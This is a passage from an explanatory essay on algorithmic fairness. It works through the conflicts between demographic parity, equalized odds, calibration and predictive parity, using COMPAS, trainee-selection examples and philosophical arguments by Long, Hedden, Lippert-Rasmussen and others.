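| Demographic parity with equal true positive rates | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 30%, 30% |
| Demographic parity with equal false positive rates | 45%, 80% | 30%, 30% | 35%, 35% |

Only the lottery, which needs no classifier, satisfies both criteria. A classifier can satisfy demographic parity and equalize one of the error rates, but the other must then differ between the groups. In the last row, an experienced worker who would repay has a 45% chance of a review, compared with 80% for a young worker who would repay.

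Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that the two criteria conflict when base rates differ. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, add a warning about official practice. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has a framework for assessing the risk profiles that authorities use to choose people for closer investigation. In it, the institute recommends checking whether each group's share of the people selected matches its share of the population, and doesn't explicitly mention error rates. Bargh and colleagues prove that this check is the same as demographic parity. A profile can therefore pass it while wrongly flagging innocent members of one group more often than innocent members of another, or fail it while treating people with the same label alike.

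They recommend that investigators look for a difference in base rates before relying on the check. This is sensible but often hard, since authorities tend to use demographic parity because they lack reliable labels. Investigators might then have to estimate the base rates, and the estimates could be wrong in the same direction as the profile.

### The conflict with predictive parity

The link between error rates and predictive values also comes from counting true and false positives. As a share of the whole group, true positives are TPR × p and false positives are FPR × (1 − p). The ratio of false to true positives is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and solving for FPR gives the identity that Chouldechova published:

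FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In group A, p/(1 − p) is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the ratio of false to true positives is 80/480 = 1/6, so FPR = 1.5 × 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.2. In group B, p/(1 − p) is 3/7 and the ratio of false to true positives is 140/240 = 7/12, so FPR = 3/7 × 7/12 × 0.8 = 0.2. The error rates are equal only because the positive predictive values differ, at about 0.86 in group A and 0.63 in group B.

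Suppose the company wanted the same predictive value in both groups while still finding 80% of the successful trainees in each. The factor p/(1 − p) is 3.5 times as large in group A as in group B, so group A's false positive rate would have to be 3.5 times as large too. In group B, the company could select only 40 of the 700 unsuccessful trainees instead of 140. It would then select 280 people from group B, and 240 of them, or 85.7%, would be successful trainees, the same percentage as in group A. But an unsuccessful trainee would have a 20% chance of selection in group A and a 5.7% chance in group B.

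The identity allows one exception. A classifier that makes no false positives has a PPV of 1 and an FPR of 0 in every group, whatever the base rates. It can miss half the successful people in each group and still satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity. It would not satisfy full sufficiency, because a larger share of the people it rejects would be successful in the group with the higher base rate. In practice, few institutions can predict human behaviour well enough to rule out false positives without rejecting almost everyone.

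Otherwise, when base rates are unequal, a decision-maker can equalize at most two of predictive values, false positive rates and false negative rates. Chouldechova thinks it is generally undesirable to keep predictive values equal and let one of the error rates differ, because this helps people with one label at the expense of people with the other. In at least some cases, it may be better to give up predictive parity, either by choosing a different score or by setting a different cutoff for each group. In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie identify the largest sets of common criteria that one classifier can satisfy together.

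### The theorem about scores

Many institutions use scores instead of yes-or-no predictions, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved a corresponding theorem for them. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among the people in a group who receive a score of, say, 0.7, 70% have a positive label. This is stricter than the definition above, which only requires a score to mean the same thing in every group.
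- Balance for the positive class: people with a positive label have the same average score in every group.
- Balance for the negative class: people with a negative label have the same average score in every group.

The balance conditions correspond to equal true and false positive rates. By the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction.

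The proof is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. Let y be the average score of people with a positive label and x the average score of people with a negative one. Then p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If p/(1 − p) differs between the groups, the equation can hold in both groups only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If a calibrated score averaged 0.8 among the successful trainees in each group, it would have to average 0.3 among the unsuccessful trainees in group A and about 0.09 among those in group B.

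Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, but a useful score may still fail to meet them. Kleinberg and colleagues' example for this case is a score that is the same for everybody, which meets all three conditions but doesn't help a decision-maker distinguish between individuals. A second theorem in the same paper shows that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the data come close to one of the two exceptions. Both theorems apply to human judgement as well as to algorithms. They take the labels as given, so they hold whether or not the labels are accurate.

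McNamara reaches the same result by a simpler route. Under calibration, the gap between the groups' average scores equals the gap between their base rates, but under equalized odds it must be smaller unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. McNamara trained a standard statistical model on ProPublica's data. The average predicted risk was 55.2% for African-American defendants and 40.7% for others, close to the base rates in the test data, 54.1% and 39.9%. Among people who did not reoffend, though, the average predicted risks were 47.8% and 36.2%.

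This model was only moderately accurate. Its average prediction was 55.7% for people who reoffended and 41.4% for people who didn't. If those two averages had applied to both groups, as balance requires, the predicted gap between the groups would have been about 2 points instead of 14.5. So with weak predictors, equalized odds can require scores that hide most of a real difference in recorded outcomes.

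### Calibrated scores and the decisions based on them

The theorem doesn't prevent an institution from using a calibrated score to make decisions that satisfy equalized odds. It could leave the scores unchanged and adjust only the decisions, using the method Hardt and colleagues devised. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* describes similar work by Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar (2021), which requires the scores to be calibrated and only the resulting decisions to have equal error rates. A judge or loan officer would still see scores that meant the same thing in every group. The decisions would normally violate predictive parity, however, so the conflict would remain at the decision stage.

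Predictive parity can fail even when the score is perfectly calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone. Suppose that, in both groups, applicants who score 0.9 succeed 90% of the time and applicants who score 0.6 succeed 60% of the time, and that the company selects everyone with a score above 0.5. If half of those selected from group A scored 0.9 and the other half scored 0.6, then 75% of them will succeed. If only a fifth of those selected from group B scored 0.9 and the rest scored 0.6, then 66% of them will succeed, so the predictive values differ.

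*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) shows that this problem is general and arises even when the scores are the true probabilities. By contrast, a score that satisfies equalized odds or demographic parity still does so after a single threshold turns it into decisions. The paper also gives a method for finding the most accurate decisions that satisfy full sufficiency. These decisions may have to be partly random, as may decisions that satisfy equalized odds.

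The same problem undermines a well-known test for discrimination. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing outcomes among the people a lender accepts. If the women who receive loans repay more often than the men, the lender has presumably held women to a higher standard. Hertweck and Heitz explain why this doesn't follow. In the example above, the test would suggest that the company set a higher bar for group A, when it set the same bar for everyone and group A had more applicants far above it. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. A gap in predictive values, like a gap in error rates, may reflect how risk is distributed within each group rather than how the decision-maker treated anyone.

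### What the identity explains about COMPAS

ProPublica compared defendants with the same recorded outcome, while Northpointe compared defendants with the same risk rating. Other critics of ProPublica's article found that the scores were well calibrated. Chouldechova showed that because the two races had different base rates, COMPAS could not satisfy predictive parity at any cutoff without some imbalance in the error rates.

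The identity also roughly shows where the imbalance came from. In ProPublica's original data, p/(1 − p) was about 1.6 times as large for black defendants as for white ones. If predictive values and true positive rates had been equal, the false positive rate would therefore have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. COMPAS's higher true positive rate for black defendants raised the ratio, and its slightly higher predictive value for them partly offset that increase. Barenstein's correction of the data raises the 1.6 to roughly 1.8, so the explanation still holds.

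Equal error rates would have had a drawback that Northpointe's customers would have noticed. If COMPAS had produced the same error rates for black defendants as it did for white ones, then in the original data 70% of black defendants rated higher-risk would have been arrested again, compared with 59% of white defendants with that rating. A judge who knew this would have had reason to treat the same rating as more serious when the defendant was black.

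Equalizing only the false positive rates, while keeping predictive values equal, looks worse. Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS would then have had to miss about 70% of the black defendants who were arrested again, instead of the 28% it actually missed.

The imbalance can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a sentencing rule that gives everyone with a higher-risk rating the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the races equals the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties. If that gap were twelve months, ProPublica's figures would mean that black defendants who would not reoffend served about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants who would not reoffend.

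Differences in criminal record do not account for the whole gap either. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. Because of the identity, Northpointe could not have satisfied both sides' criteria at once. Which criterion it should have satisfied depends on a moral argument about what people with the same label, or the same score, are owed.

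### When people respond to the classifier

All these conflicts arise from unequal base rates, and the theorems treat base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* drops that assumption. In its model, people know how the classifier works and choose whether to comply with some requirement, such as reporting their income honestly. Complying has a cost, which varies from person to person. The classifier then makes a favourable or unfavourable decision about each person, based on imperfect evidence of whether that person complied.

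Let r be the value of a favourable decision to someone, which the paper calls the stakes. Complying raises the chance of a favourable decision from FPR to TPR, so it is worthwhile when

cost of complying ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

If a favourable decision is worth $1,000 and the rates are 0.8 and 0.2, anyone who can comply for $600 or less will do so. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose costs are within that limit. The institution can therefore change the base rate by changing the stakes.

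The paper proves that an institution can always reconcile equalized odds with predictive parity if it may set different stakes for different groups. The institution first adjusts the classifier so that both groups have the same error rates, then raises or lowers the stakes until the same share of each group complies. With the same error rates and the same base rate, the two groups have identical error tables in percentage terms, so their selection rates also match.

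Whether the groups really need different stakes depends on how their costs are distributed. The paper works through three cases:

| Costs of complying | Comply without any incentive | What equalizes the base rates | Comply afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher across the board in group 2 | 50% of group 1, 16% of group 2 | A larger reward for group 2 | 50% of each |
| Higher on average in group 2, more varied in group 1 | 50% of group 1, 16% of group 2 | The same large reward for both | 84% of each |
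| Lower on average in group 2, more varied in group 1 | 50% of group 1, 84% of group 2 | The same penalty for complying, for both | 16% of each |

In the second case, the institution satisfies both criteria, treats the groups alike and encourages compliance. The third case shows that meeting every statistical criterion can make things worse, since the institution achieves equality by discouraging the behavior it wants. The first case probably matters most, because one group faces higher costs at every level, as one might expect where disadvantage is widespread. Equal stakes can never equalize the base rates in that case. To equalize them, the institution has to attach different consequences to the same decision, for instance by giving group 2 a larger benefit for passing or a heavier fine for failing.

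Governments do something similar when they scale fines to income or restrict benefits to people with low incomes. But those policies depend on each person's circumstances, whereas the stakes in the model depend only on group. A rich member of group 2 would therefore get the larger reward, and a poor member of group 1 would not. The paper leaves open whether that would be justified.

The method also works only for behaviour that people can still change. It suits tax compliance, but not medical diagnosis or decisions based on a past criminal record. The model also assumes that the label accurately records what each person chose to do. If the trainee company's supervisors marked down group B regardless of performance, a bigger reward could lead more of its members to work hard without equalizing the recorded base rates.

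## Whether unequal error rates are unfair when the labels are correct

Suppose the trainee company's supervisors rated every trainee's success correctly, and success on the scheme is the right ground for giving someone a place. The classifier might still miss more of the good trainees in group B than in group A. Several philosophers and computer scientists think this isn't unfair to the ones it misses in group B, because a company that holds every applicant to the same standard will usually produce such a gap.

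### How one standard produces unequal error rates

Suppose the company scores each applicant by their true chance of success, which is either 0.8 or 0.2, and selects everyone who scores above 0.5. The groups differ only in how many of their members have each score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a score of 0.8 | 500 | 200 |
| Applicants with a score of 0.2 | 500 | 800 |
| Applicants who would succeed | 500 | 320 |
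| Of those selected, would succeed | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| True positive rate | 400/500 = 80% | 160/320 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/680 = 6% |

A given score predicts the same chance of success in both groups, the company uses the same threshold for both, and 80% of the people it selects from each group succeed. But it misses half the good trainees in group B and only a fifth of those in group A, because more of group B's good trainees have low scores. To select 80% of group B's good trainees, as it does in group A, the company would have to accept 480 of the 800 low scorers in group B while rejecting everyone in group A with the same score, and 384 of those 480 would fail.

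*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) traces such gaps in error rates to inframarginality, which also undermines Becker's test for discrimination. A threshold determines decisions about people near it, but an error rate averages over everyone with the same label, including people far from the threshold. Error rates can differ even when base rates are equal, as *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) illustrates with two imaginary populations that have the same average risk. The paper adds that an algorithm's auditor, who can read its thresholds directly, doesn't need to infer them from error rates.

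Researchers can't directly observe the thresholds police officers use, so they have to estimate them. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) estimates thresholds and risk distributions together, using data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. It finds that differences in risk can make Becker's test misleading in practice as well as in theory.

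The objection is a strong reply to anyone who treats an error gap as proof of a double standard, but it is a weaker defence of the company, because a risk distribution depends partly on what the company measures. Suppose the company collects nothing useful about group B and gives every member the group's average score, 0.32. The score is still calibrated and the threshold is still 0.5, but the company rejects all 1,000 applicants from group B, including the 320 who would succeed. Checking the threshold would not reveal the problem, but checking group B's true positive rate, which is zero, would.

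### Long's grader

The philosopher Robert Long accepts that a procedure that uses calibrated scores can be unfair, for instance when somebody chose it to disadvantage a group. But Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, denies that unequal false positive rates are ever unfair in themselves. His main example is a teacher who grades papers from two sections of a course, where every paper deserves either an A or a B. Section 1 has 20 true A papers and 10 true B papers, and section 2 has 10 true A papers and 20 true B papers. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and in each section 80% of the Bs are correct. So 2 of the 20 true A papers in section 1 wrongly get a B, a false positive rate of 10%, compared with 4 of the 10 in section 2, or 40%.

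Filbert, a student in section 2 whose A paper got a B, complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long answers with what he calls the no-preference argument:

1. A higher false positive rate in Filbert's section gives him no reason to wish he had been in the other one.
2. If an inequality gives nobody a reason to prefer belonging to another group, nobody has a fairness complaint based on it.
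3. If nobody has such a complaint, the inequality isn't enough to make the procedure unfair.

In support of the first step, Long points out that a B has a 20% chance of being wrong in either section. He then supposes that the teacher had graded section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs, 3 of them wrong. The error rates would then be 15% in section 1 and 40% in section 2, yet Filbert would be better off staying in section 2.

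Filbert wants to know how likely an A paper is to get a B, but the 20% is the chance that a B is a mistake. If the teacher's grade depends only on the paper, Filbert's paper would get a B in either section and Long is right. But the teacher misjudges A papers four times as often in section 2, and Long's numbers fit two explanations for this. The A papers in section 2 may be closer to the borderline, or the teacher may expect less of that section, in which case Filbert has good reason to wish he had been in section 1.

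This is easier to see in a larger version of the example, with 606 papers. In that version, each grade is equally reliable across sections, whereas in Long's version only the Bs are.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True A papers that get an A | 200 of 201 | 2 of 102 |
| True B papers that get a B | 2 of 102 | 200 of 201 |
| A grades that are correct | 200 of 300 | 2 of 3 |
| B grades that are correct | 2 of 3 | 200 of 300 |

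In each section, two thirds of the As and two thirds of the Bs are correct, but a student who deserves an A almost always gets one in section 1 and almost never does in section 2. This teacher grades 404 papers correctly, two more than a teacher who gave everyone in section 1 an A and everyone in section 2 a B without reading the papers.

Long could reply that the wrong would then be grading by section, and that the error gap would only be a symptom of it. That seems correct, and he does allow that gaps can be a reason to examine a procedure more closely. But then the first step of his argument depends on how the teacher arrives at the grades, which equal predictive values don't establish.

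His other argument is that equalizing false positive rates would often be absurd. Suppose the organizers of a caving trip must exclude anyone over six feet tall, but know only the length of each person's stride. A man and a woman with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. Because men are taller on average, a single cutoff might exclude, among people who would have fitted, 40 of 80 men and 20 of 100 women. To close the gap, the organizers would have to exclude some women while admitting men with the same stride, and those women seem to have done nothing to deserve that.

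Long also imagines officials using COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of a new arrest. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher risk threshold for black defendants, who would receive less money. This case is less decisive than the first, because when a positive prediction brings a benefit, the people with a grievance are those the scheme misses. COMPAS missed a larger share of the white defendants who had a new arrest than of the black ones, so the white defendants might have some complaint. Still, the example shows that equalizing error rates does not necessarily help the more disadvantaged group.

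### Hedden's coins

Brian Hedden, another philosopher, tries to remove every doubt about how the predictions come about. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021), each person receives a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. Every coin has a label stating its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the label, uses that number as the person's risk score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No other method can be expected to predict as well, and the algorithm takes no notice of rooms. Suppose the coins land exactly as often as their labels imply:

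| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Heads predictions that are right | 3/4 | 3/5 |

The base rates are equal, so the incompatibility theorems don't apply, but both error rates still differ because room A has mostly clear cases and room B has mostly doubtful ones. Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden examines, the algorithm satisfies only calibration within groups. The ten it violates include demographic parity and equal predictive values. Since nobody treats anyone unfairly here, Hedden concludes that none of those ten is a necessary condition of fairness, and that violating them isn't even slightly unfair.

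Hedden admits that room membership, unlike race, has no history of oppression behind it and doesn't affect anyone's coin, and that real groups with equal base rates probably have similar risk distributions. He replies that a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim of necessity. He adds that one could sort real borrowers or defendants into rooms at random, and that even if injustice had shaped their lives, a calibrated algorithm would not be treating them unfairly because of their room.

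The example refutes the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, but it is less relevant to lending or bail. The number on a coin is all there is to know about how it will land, so nobody could reduce the errors in room B by investigating further. A lender often could learn more about the applicants it finds hard to judge. People in the example were also assigned to rooms by a fair lottery, which gave everyone the same chance of being a doubtful case, but no such lottery assigns people their race or sex.

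### Two scenarios with the same statistics

Hardt and colleagues anticipated part of this dispute. They constructed two scenarios to show the limits of tests based on outcomes, and both could describe a lender that predicts repayment.

In the first example, the groups repay at different rates. The lender knows each applicant's financial activity, which reflects whether they will repay and is related to group only through repayment. It also knows which language the applicant speaks at home, which reveals their group. The most accurate score uses both, so it is higher or lower depending on the applicant's group. A score based on financial activity alone would be less accurate but would satisfy equalized odds.

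In the second, repayment depends only on wealth, and one group is wealthier. The most accurate score is wealth itself, which violates equalized odds. To satisfy the criterion, the lender has to subtract points from members of the wealthier group and add points for members of the other.

Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that the labels, groups, accurate scores and repaired scores have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. The repayment rates are 88% and 12%. If the lender approves everyone whose chance of repaying is above one half, the accurate score gives a false positive rate of 50% in one group and 2.3% in the other. An auditor would find these figures whether the lender was profiling people by language or judging them by wealth. The repair is also numerically the same, but it removes profiling in the first scenario and introduces an adjustment by group in the second.

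The paper shows that even with a complete list of the features, the auditor couldn't tell the two scenarios apart without knowing something about what the features mean or how they cause one another. Calibration has this limitation as much as equalized odds does. The accurate score is calibrated in both scenarios, so a lender that profiles people by the language they speak passes the only test that Hedden doesn't reject.

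Long's first premise applies differently to the two scenarios. In the wealth scenario, an applicant whose wealth stayed the same would get the same score in either group, and so would gain nothing by switching, but in the language scenario, an applicant with the same financial record would get a better score in the other group.

Hardt and colleagues therefore offer their criterion as a prompt for investigation, not as proof that a classifier is fair or unfair, and the later textbook does the same. Fleisher develops this idea in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, arguing that it is a mistake to treat such criteria as necessary conditions when auditing a model or as sufficient conditions when training one. Hedden also accepts that the criteria can serve as evidence, but adds that the strength of the evidence depends on the mix of clear and doubtful cases in each group. Auditors would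 therefore have to estimate that mix before drawing any conclusion from a gap in error rates.

### What innocent people can claim

Someone who thinks error rates matter in themselves needs a reason why people with the same label should face the same risk of error. The most natural one comes from criminal trials. Di Bello and O'Neil (2020) defend a principle they call equal protection, which says that innocent defendants facing comparably serious charges should run the same risk of mistaken conviction. This principle explains why convicting people partly because they fit a profile seems wrong even when the profile is statistically sound. The practice exposes innocent people who fit the profile to a higher risk of conviction than innocent people who don't.

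Long suspects that intuitions like this come from a different kind of case. Suppose the organizers of the caving trip know exactly which 50 men and 100 women are short enough, but have to leave out 30 of them for lack of space. Fairness requires a lottery that gives each person the same 20% chance of missing out. But judges and lenders don't know who belongs to the innocent group. They have to weigh two possible errors for each person, given the evidence, and Long thinks they treat people fairly if they weigh those errors the same way for everyone.

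So the two sides disagree about whether fairness depends on the decision-maker's evidence or on the facts about the person. Long's view has the advantage that a conscientious judge can always follow it. But an innocent defendant's claim not to go to prison rests on being innocent, whatever the court knows. A court can also respect that claim without knowing who is innocent, for example by refusing to hear profile evidence.

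The trial argument doesn't transfer easily to bail, because whether a defendant will reoffend is usually still open when the judge decides, whereas guilt is settled before the trial begins. A defender of equalized odds can respond by changing what counts as an error. On the revised criterion, a false positive is a person the algorithm classes as high-risk whose real risk at the time of the decision is below the threshold, whatever happens later. Hedden's algorithm then makes no errors, since everyone it predicts as heads has a coin that favours heads. His counterexample therefore doesn't work against the revised criterion, and the gap in the trainee table above disappears.

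The revised criterion still matters when the evidence is misleading about people's risk. The COMPAS questionnaire covers employment, housing and friends' criminal behaviour. Poverty can make low-risk people look risky on questions like these, so low-risk people from poor communities may face more false alarms than those from rich ones. This seems unfair, and it could happen even with a perfectly calibrated score. But the revised criterion is hard to apply because nobody records a person's real risk. ProPublica's false positives include any defendants who were dangerous but happened not to reoffend, so its error rates don't directly show whether COMPAS meets the criterion. An auditor who adopted it would have to argue about what the evidence misses, and an error table would help very little.

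The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives a different reason for caring about error rates. As Loi and Heitz summarize her view, calibration mainly concerns what to believe, whereas a gap in error rates may imply that a decision-maker cares more about one kind of mistake in one group than in another. COMPAS's false positive rate was 1.6 times its false negative rate for black defendants and about half its false negative rate for white defendants, which looks like more caution towards black defendants. But a uniform policy can produce the same pattern. In the trainee table, the ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate is 1 in group A and about 0.12 in group B, although the company weighs mistakes the same way in both. The ratio can therefore be no more than possible evidence of unfairness, which is how Hellman treats it.

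### A hiring committee that is not calibrated

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that fairness requires calibration, even if it doesn't require equal error rates. He imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for a job. Because past discrimination kept women from gaining experience, 180 of the men are qualified and only 20 of the women. A hiring committee correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified applicants of each sex. It deems 194 men qualified, of whom 162 (84%) are, and 66 women qualified, of whom 18 (27%) are.

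The committee satisfies equalized odds but is badly miscalibrated. Researchers often test employers for bias by sending out identical applications under male and female names. Such a test would find no bias here, because changing an applicant's sex would not change the decision. Few people would think the men had grounds for complaint. Even if the committee gave every man five extra points, the men it approved might still be more likely to be qualified than the women it approved, in which case anyone who thinks fairness requires calibration would have to say that the men were still victims of bias.

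Lippert-Rasmussen then argues that if Long's reasoning defeats Filbert's complaint, it also defeats another one. An unqualified man whom the committee rejected might complain that a larger share of the approved women than of the approved men were unqualified. But his chance of being wrongly approved would have been the same 10% if he had been a woman, so he has no reason to wish he had been one.

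Most people think miscalibration is acceptable in this hiring case, but many think it is unfair in sentencing. Lippert-Rasmussen looks for a relevant difference between the two and rejects several possibilities, such as the use of an algorithm, the state's involvement, and the fact that punishment harms people while a job benefits them. He concludes that calibration isn't necessary in sentencing either, at least where the miscalibration only reflects different base rates.

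Another difference may matter more. In the hiring example, applicants are already qualified or unqualified, and their applications are signs of which they are. Anyone who reads these signs in the same way for everybody will make errors at the same rates in each group, provided that qualified men and qualified women produce similar applications. In the coin example, a coin's bias comes first and helps to determine the outcome, so anyone who reads the labels in the same way for everybody will have calibrated scores. The language and wealth scenarios also differ in this respect. Each side in the debate has therefore chosen an example in which even-handed treatment happens to produce its preferred statistic. Medical diagnosis is closer to the hiring example, while bail decisions seem closer to the coin example because judges use facts such as age and criminal record to forecast future behaviour.

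Lippert-Rasmussen claims only that sacrificing calibration to equalize error rates could, in principle, serve fairness. Part of his case rests on a view about who has the burden of proof. He doesn't claim that judges should adjust risk scores by race. Public safety and the legitimacy of the courts also matter.

### Who bears the cost of an error

Loi and Heitz think the choice between the criteria depends on whom the scores affect and how. They support this with two examples, which they judge by Lippert-Rasmussen's account of discrimination. On that account, a practice of this kind is discriminatory only if it leaves one group worse off or comes from animosity or contempt.

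Ann and Bob use a service that scores each film by how likely they are to enjoy it. Watching a film they enjoy is worth 1, watching one they don't enjoy is worth −1, and skipping a film is worth 0. Watching a film they have a probability p of enjoying is therefore worth 2p − 1 on average, so they should watch whenever p is above 0.5. If the scores are calibrated for women but not for men, Bob will sometimes watch films he should skip and skip films he should watch. Men in general end up worse off, and Loi and Heitz consider this discrimination. Equal error rates wouldn't prevent it. Men and women might make equally many wrong choices, but if the men watched films they had a 10% chance of enjoying and the women watched films they had a 40% chance of enjoying, each mistake would leave a man 0.8 worse off on average and a woman 0.2 worse off.

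The other example is a judge deciding on parole. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm whenever the judge keeps someone in prison who would not have reoffended, and none otherwise. If the judge makes this mistake at the same rate for men and women who would not have reoffended, the two groups suffer the same average harm. A "high risk" rating may then mean something different for men and for women, but neither group is worse off because of it, so on this account nobody suffers discrimination.

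The judge example depends on averaging only over the people who would not have reoffended, as Loi and Heitz acknowledge. Suppose 80% of women and 50% of men would not reoffend, and the judge wrongly detains 30% of those people in each group. That is 24 of every 100 women and 15 of every 100 men. Averaged over all prisoners, women do worse, and preventing that would require unequal error rates. Loi and Heitz suggest that the narrower average may be justified if people who would reoffend deserve different treatment from people who wouldn't. Fairness therefore requires equal error rates only if we accept a moral claim about who deserves what.

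### Group averages and individual chances

Di Bello and O'Neil's principle concerns the risk each innocent person faces, whereas equalized odds compares group averages. Suppose an algorithm wrongly flags 30% of the innocent people in each of two groups. In the first group, it might flag 30% in every neighbourhood. In the second, it might flag 60% of the half who live on one side of the city and none of the half who live on the other. Equalized odds can still hold, but innocent people in the second group face very different risks depending on where they live.

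Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, use this distinction against Sune Holm, who had interpreted error-rate criteria as applications of John Broome's theory of fairness. They argue that Broome's principle here requires equal chances for actual individuals, which the criteria don't provide. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion and proposes a stricter standard, "error fairness", which requires that prediction errors not vary systematically with any feature of a person, observed or not. Comparing a few groups can't guarantee this. The standard is also very demanding, because an imperfect algorithm that always gives the same answer to people with the same features will nearly always tend to be wrong about some kind of person.

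The same point weakens Long's position. He tells a defendant with a high score that the risk of error was 20%, whatever the false positive rate for the defendant's race. But that 20% is also an average over everyone with the same score. Calibration and equalized odds both describe what happens to groups, and a defendant belongs to many groups at once.

Long accepts some reasons for still caring about the average in a particular group. If a large share of the harmless people in one community are in jail, the damage to families and neighbourhoods may build up, so each further mistake does more harm there than elsewhere. Other people may also start to treat members of the group as dangerous because the system so often does. Long thinks such extra harm would justify a higher threshold for detaining members of that group, but the right threshold would depend on the size of the harm and might leave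 the error rates unequal.

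## The moral assumption that equalized odds makes about labels

Di Bello and O'Neil's principle protects innocent defendants because innocence gives a person a claim to acquittal. Equalized odds compares people with the same recorded label, whatever that label is. It can express a principle like theirs only if people with the same label have equal claims. Several computer scientists and philosophers have tried to state this assumption exactly by working out when equalized odds amounts to equality of opportunity.

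### Equality of opportunity in Rawls and Roemer

The weakest version of equality of opportunity requires only that the best-qualified applicant gets the position. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, explain its main weakness with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A society lets any child compete to become a warrior and chooses the winners by skill, but only warriors' children get enough food and training to win, so the outcome still depends on birth.

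The philosopher John Rawls therefore asked for more. On his view, people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever family they come from. Economists later turned this into a formula. They divide the influences on a person's outcome into circumstance, c, for which nobody should hold the person accountable, and effort, e, for which others may. ("Effort" is a loose name, since it also covers talent and ambition.) Let F(u | c, e) be the share of people with circumstance c and effort e whose outcome is u or worse. The principle is then

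F(u | c, e) = F(u | c′, e), for every u and e and any two circumstances c and c′

Two people who make the same effort may get different outcomes through luck, but their chances must not depend on their circumstances.

The economist John Roemer pointed out that circumstances also affect how much effort people make. He proposed comparing people by their rank among others in the same circumstances. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with four job applicants, treating years of education as effort and sex as circumstance. Alice and Bob have five years each, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Rawls's principle gives Alice and Bob the same prospects. Roemer's gives Alice the same prospects as Ben, because each has the most education among applicants of their own sex, and it may give Bob a worse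 job than Alice. If there is only one job, though, the employer can't use Roemer's ranking to choose between Alice and Ben, because they tie. Arif Khan and colleagues also notice this gap.

### Deriving equalized odds

Heidari and colleagues apply these principles to classifiers. In place of effort they put the benefit a person deserves, which may depend only on things for which the person is accountable. They then define

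advantage = benefit received − benefit deserved

A classifier that gave everyone exactly what they deserved would give no one an advantage. Real classifiers make mistakes, so some people get more than they deserve and others get less. Rawls's principle requires that people who deserve the same have the same chance of each level of advantage, whichever group they belong to.

Two assumptions turn this into equalized odds: that people deserve what the label records, so the benefit deserved is Y, and that they receive what the classifier predicts, so the benefit received is Ŷ. The principle then becomes

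P(Ŷ − Y = u | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ − Y = u | Y = y, A = b), for every u and y

Everyone whom this equation compares has the same label y, so Ŷ − Y equals u exactly when Ŷ equals u + y. Writing ŷ for u + y gives

P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y, A = b)

which is equalized odds.

On these assumptions, a trainee in the scheme who is rated successful deserves 1 and any other trainee deserves 0. A successful trainee whom the classifier rejects has an advantage of −1, and an unsuccessful one whom it selects has an advantage of +1. In each group, 20% of the successful trainees have −1 and 20% of the others have +1, so equally deserving people have equal prospects. But this holds only if the supervisor's rating determines who deserves a place. If supervisors marked down good trainees in group B, the calculation assigns 0 to some trainees who deserve 1.

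Heidari and colleagues conclude that nobody should use equalized odds as a measure of equal opportunity before investigating whether people with the same label are equally deserving. They think the assumption will often be doubtful, since labels at best describe the current state of affairs, which past injustice may have shaped.

### Which assumptions can be relaxed

The proof shows that the two assumptions are enough to produce equalized odds, not that they are the only ones that would. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) relaxes the assumption about benefits. Among people with a positive label, let a "yes" be worth s to each person and a "no" be worth t. A group's average benefit is then

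t + (s − t) × TPR

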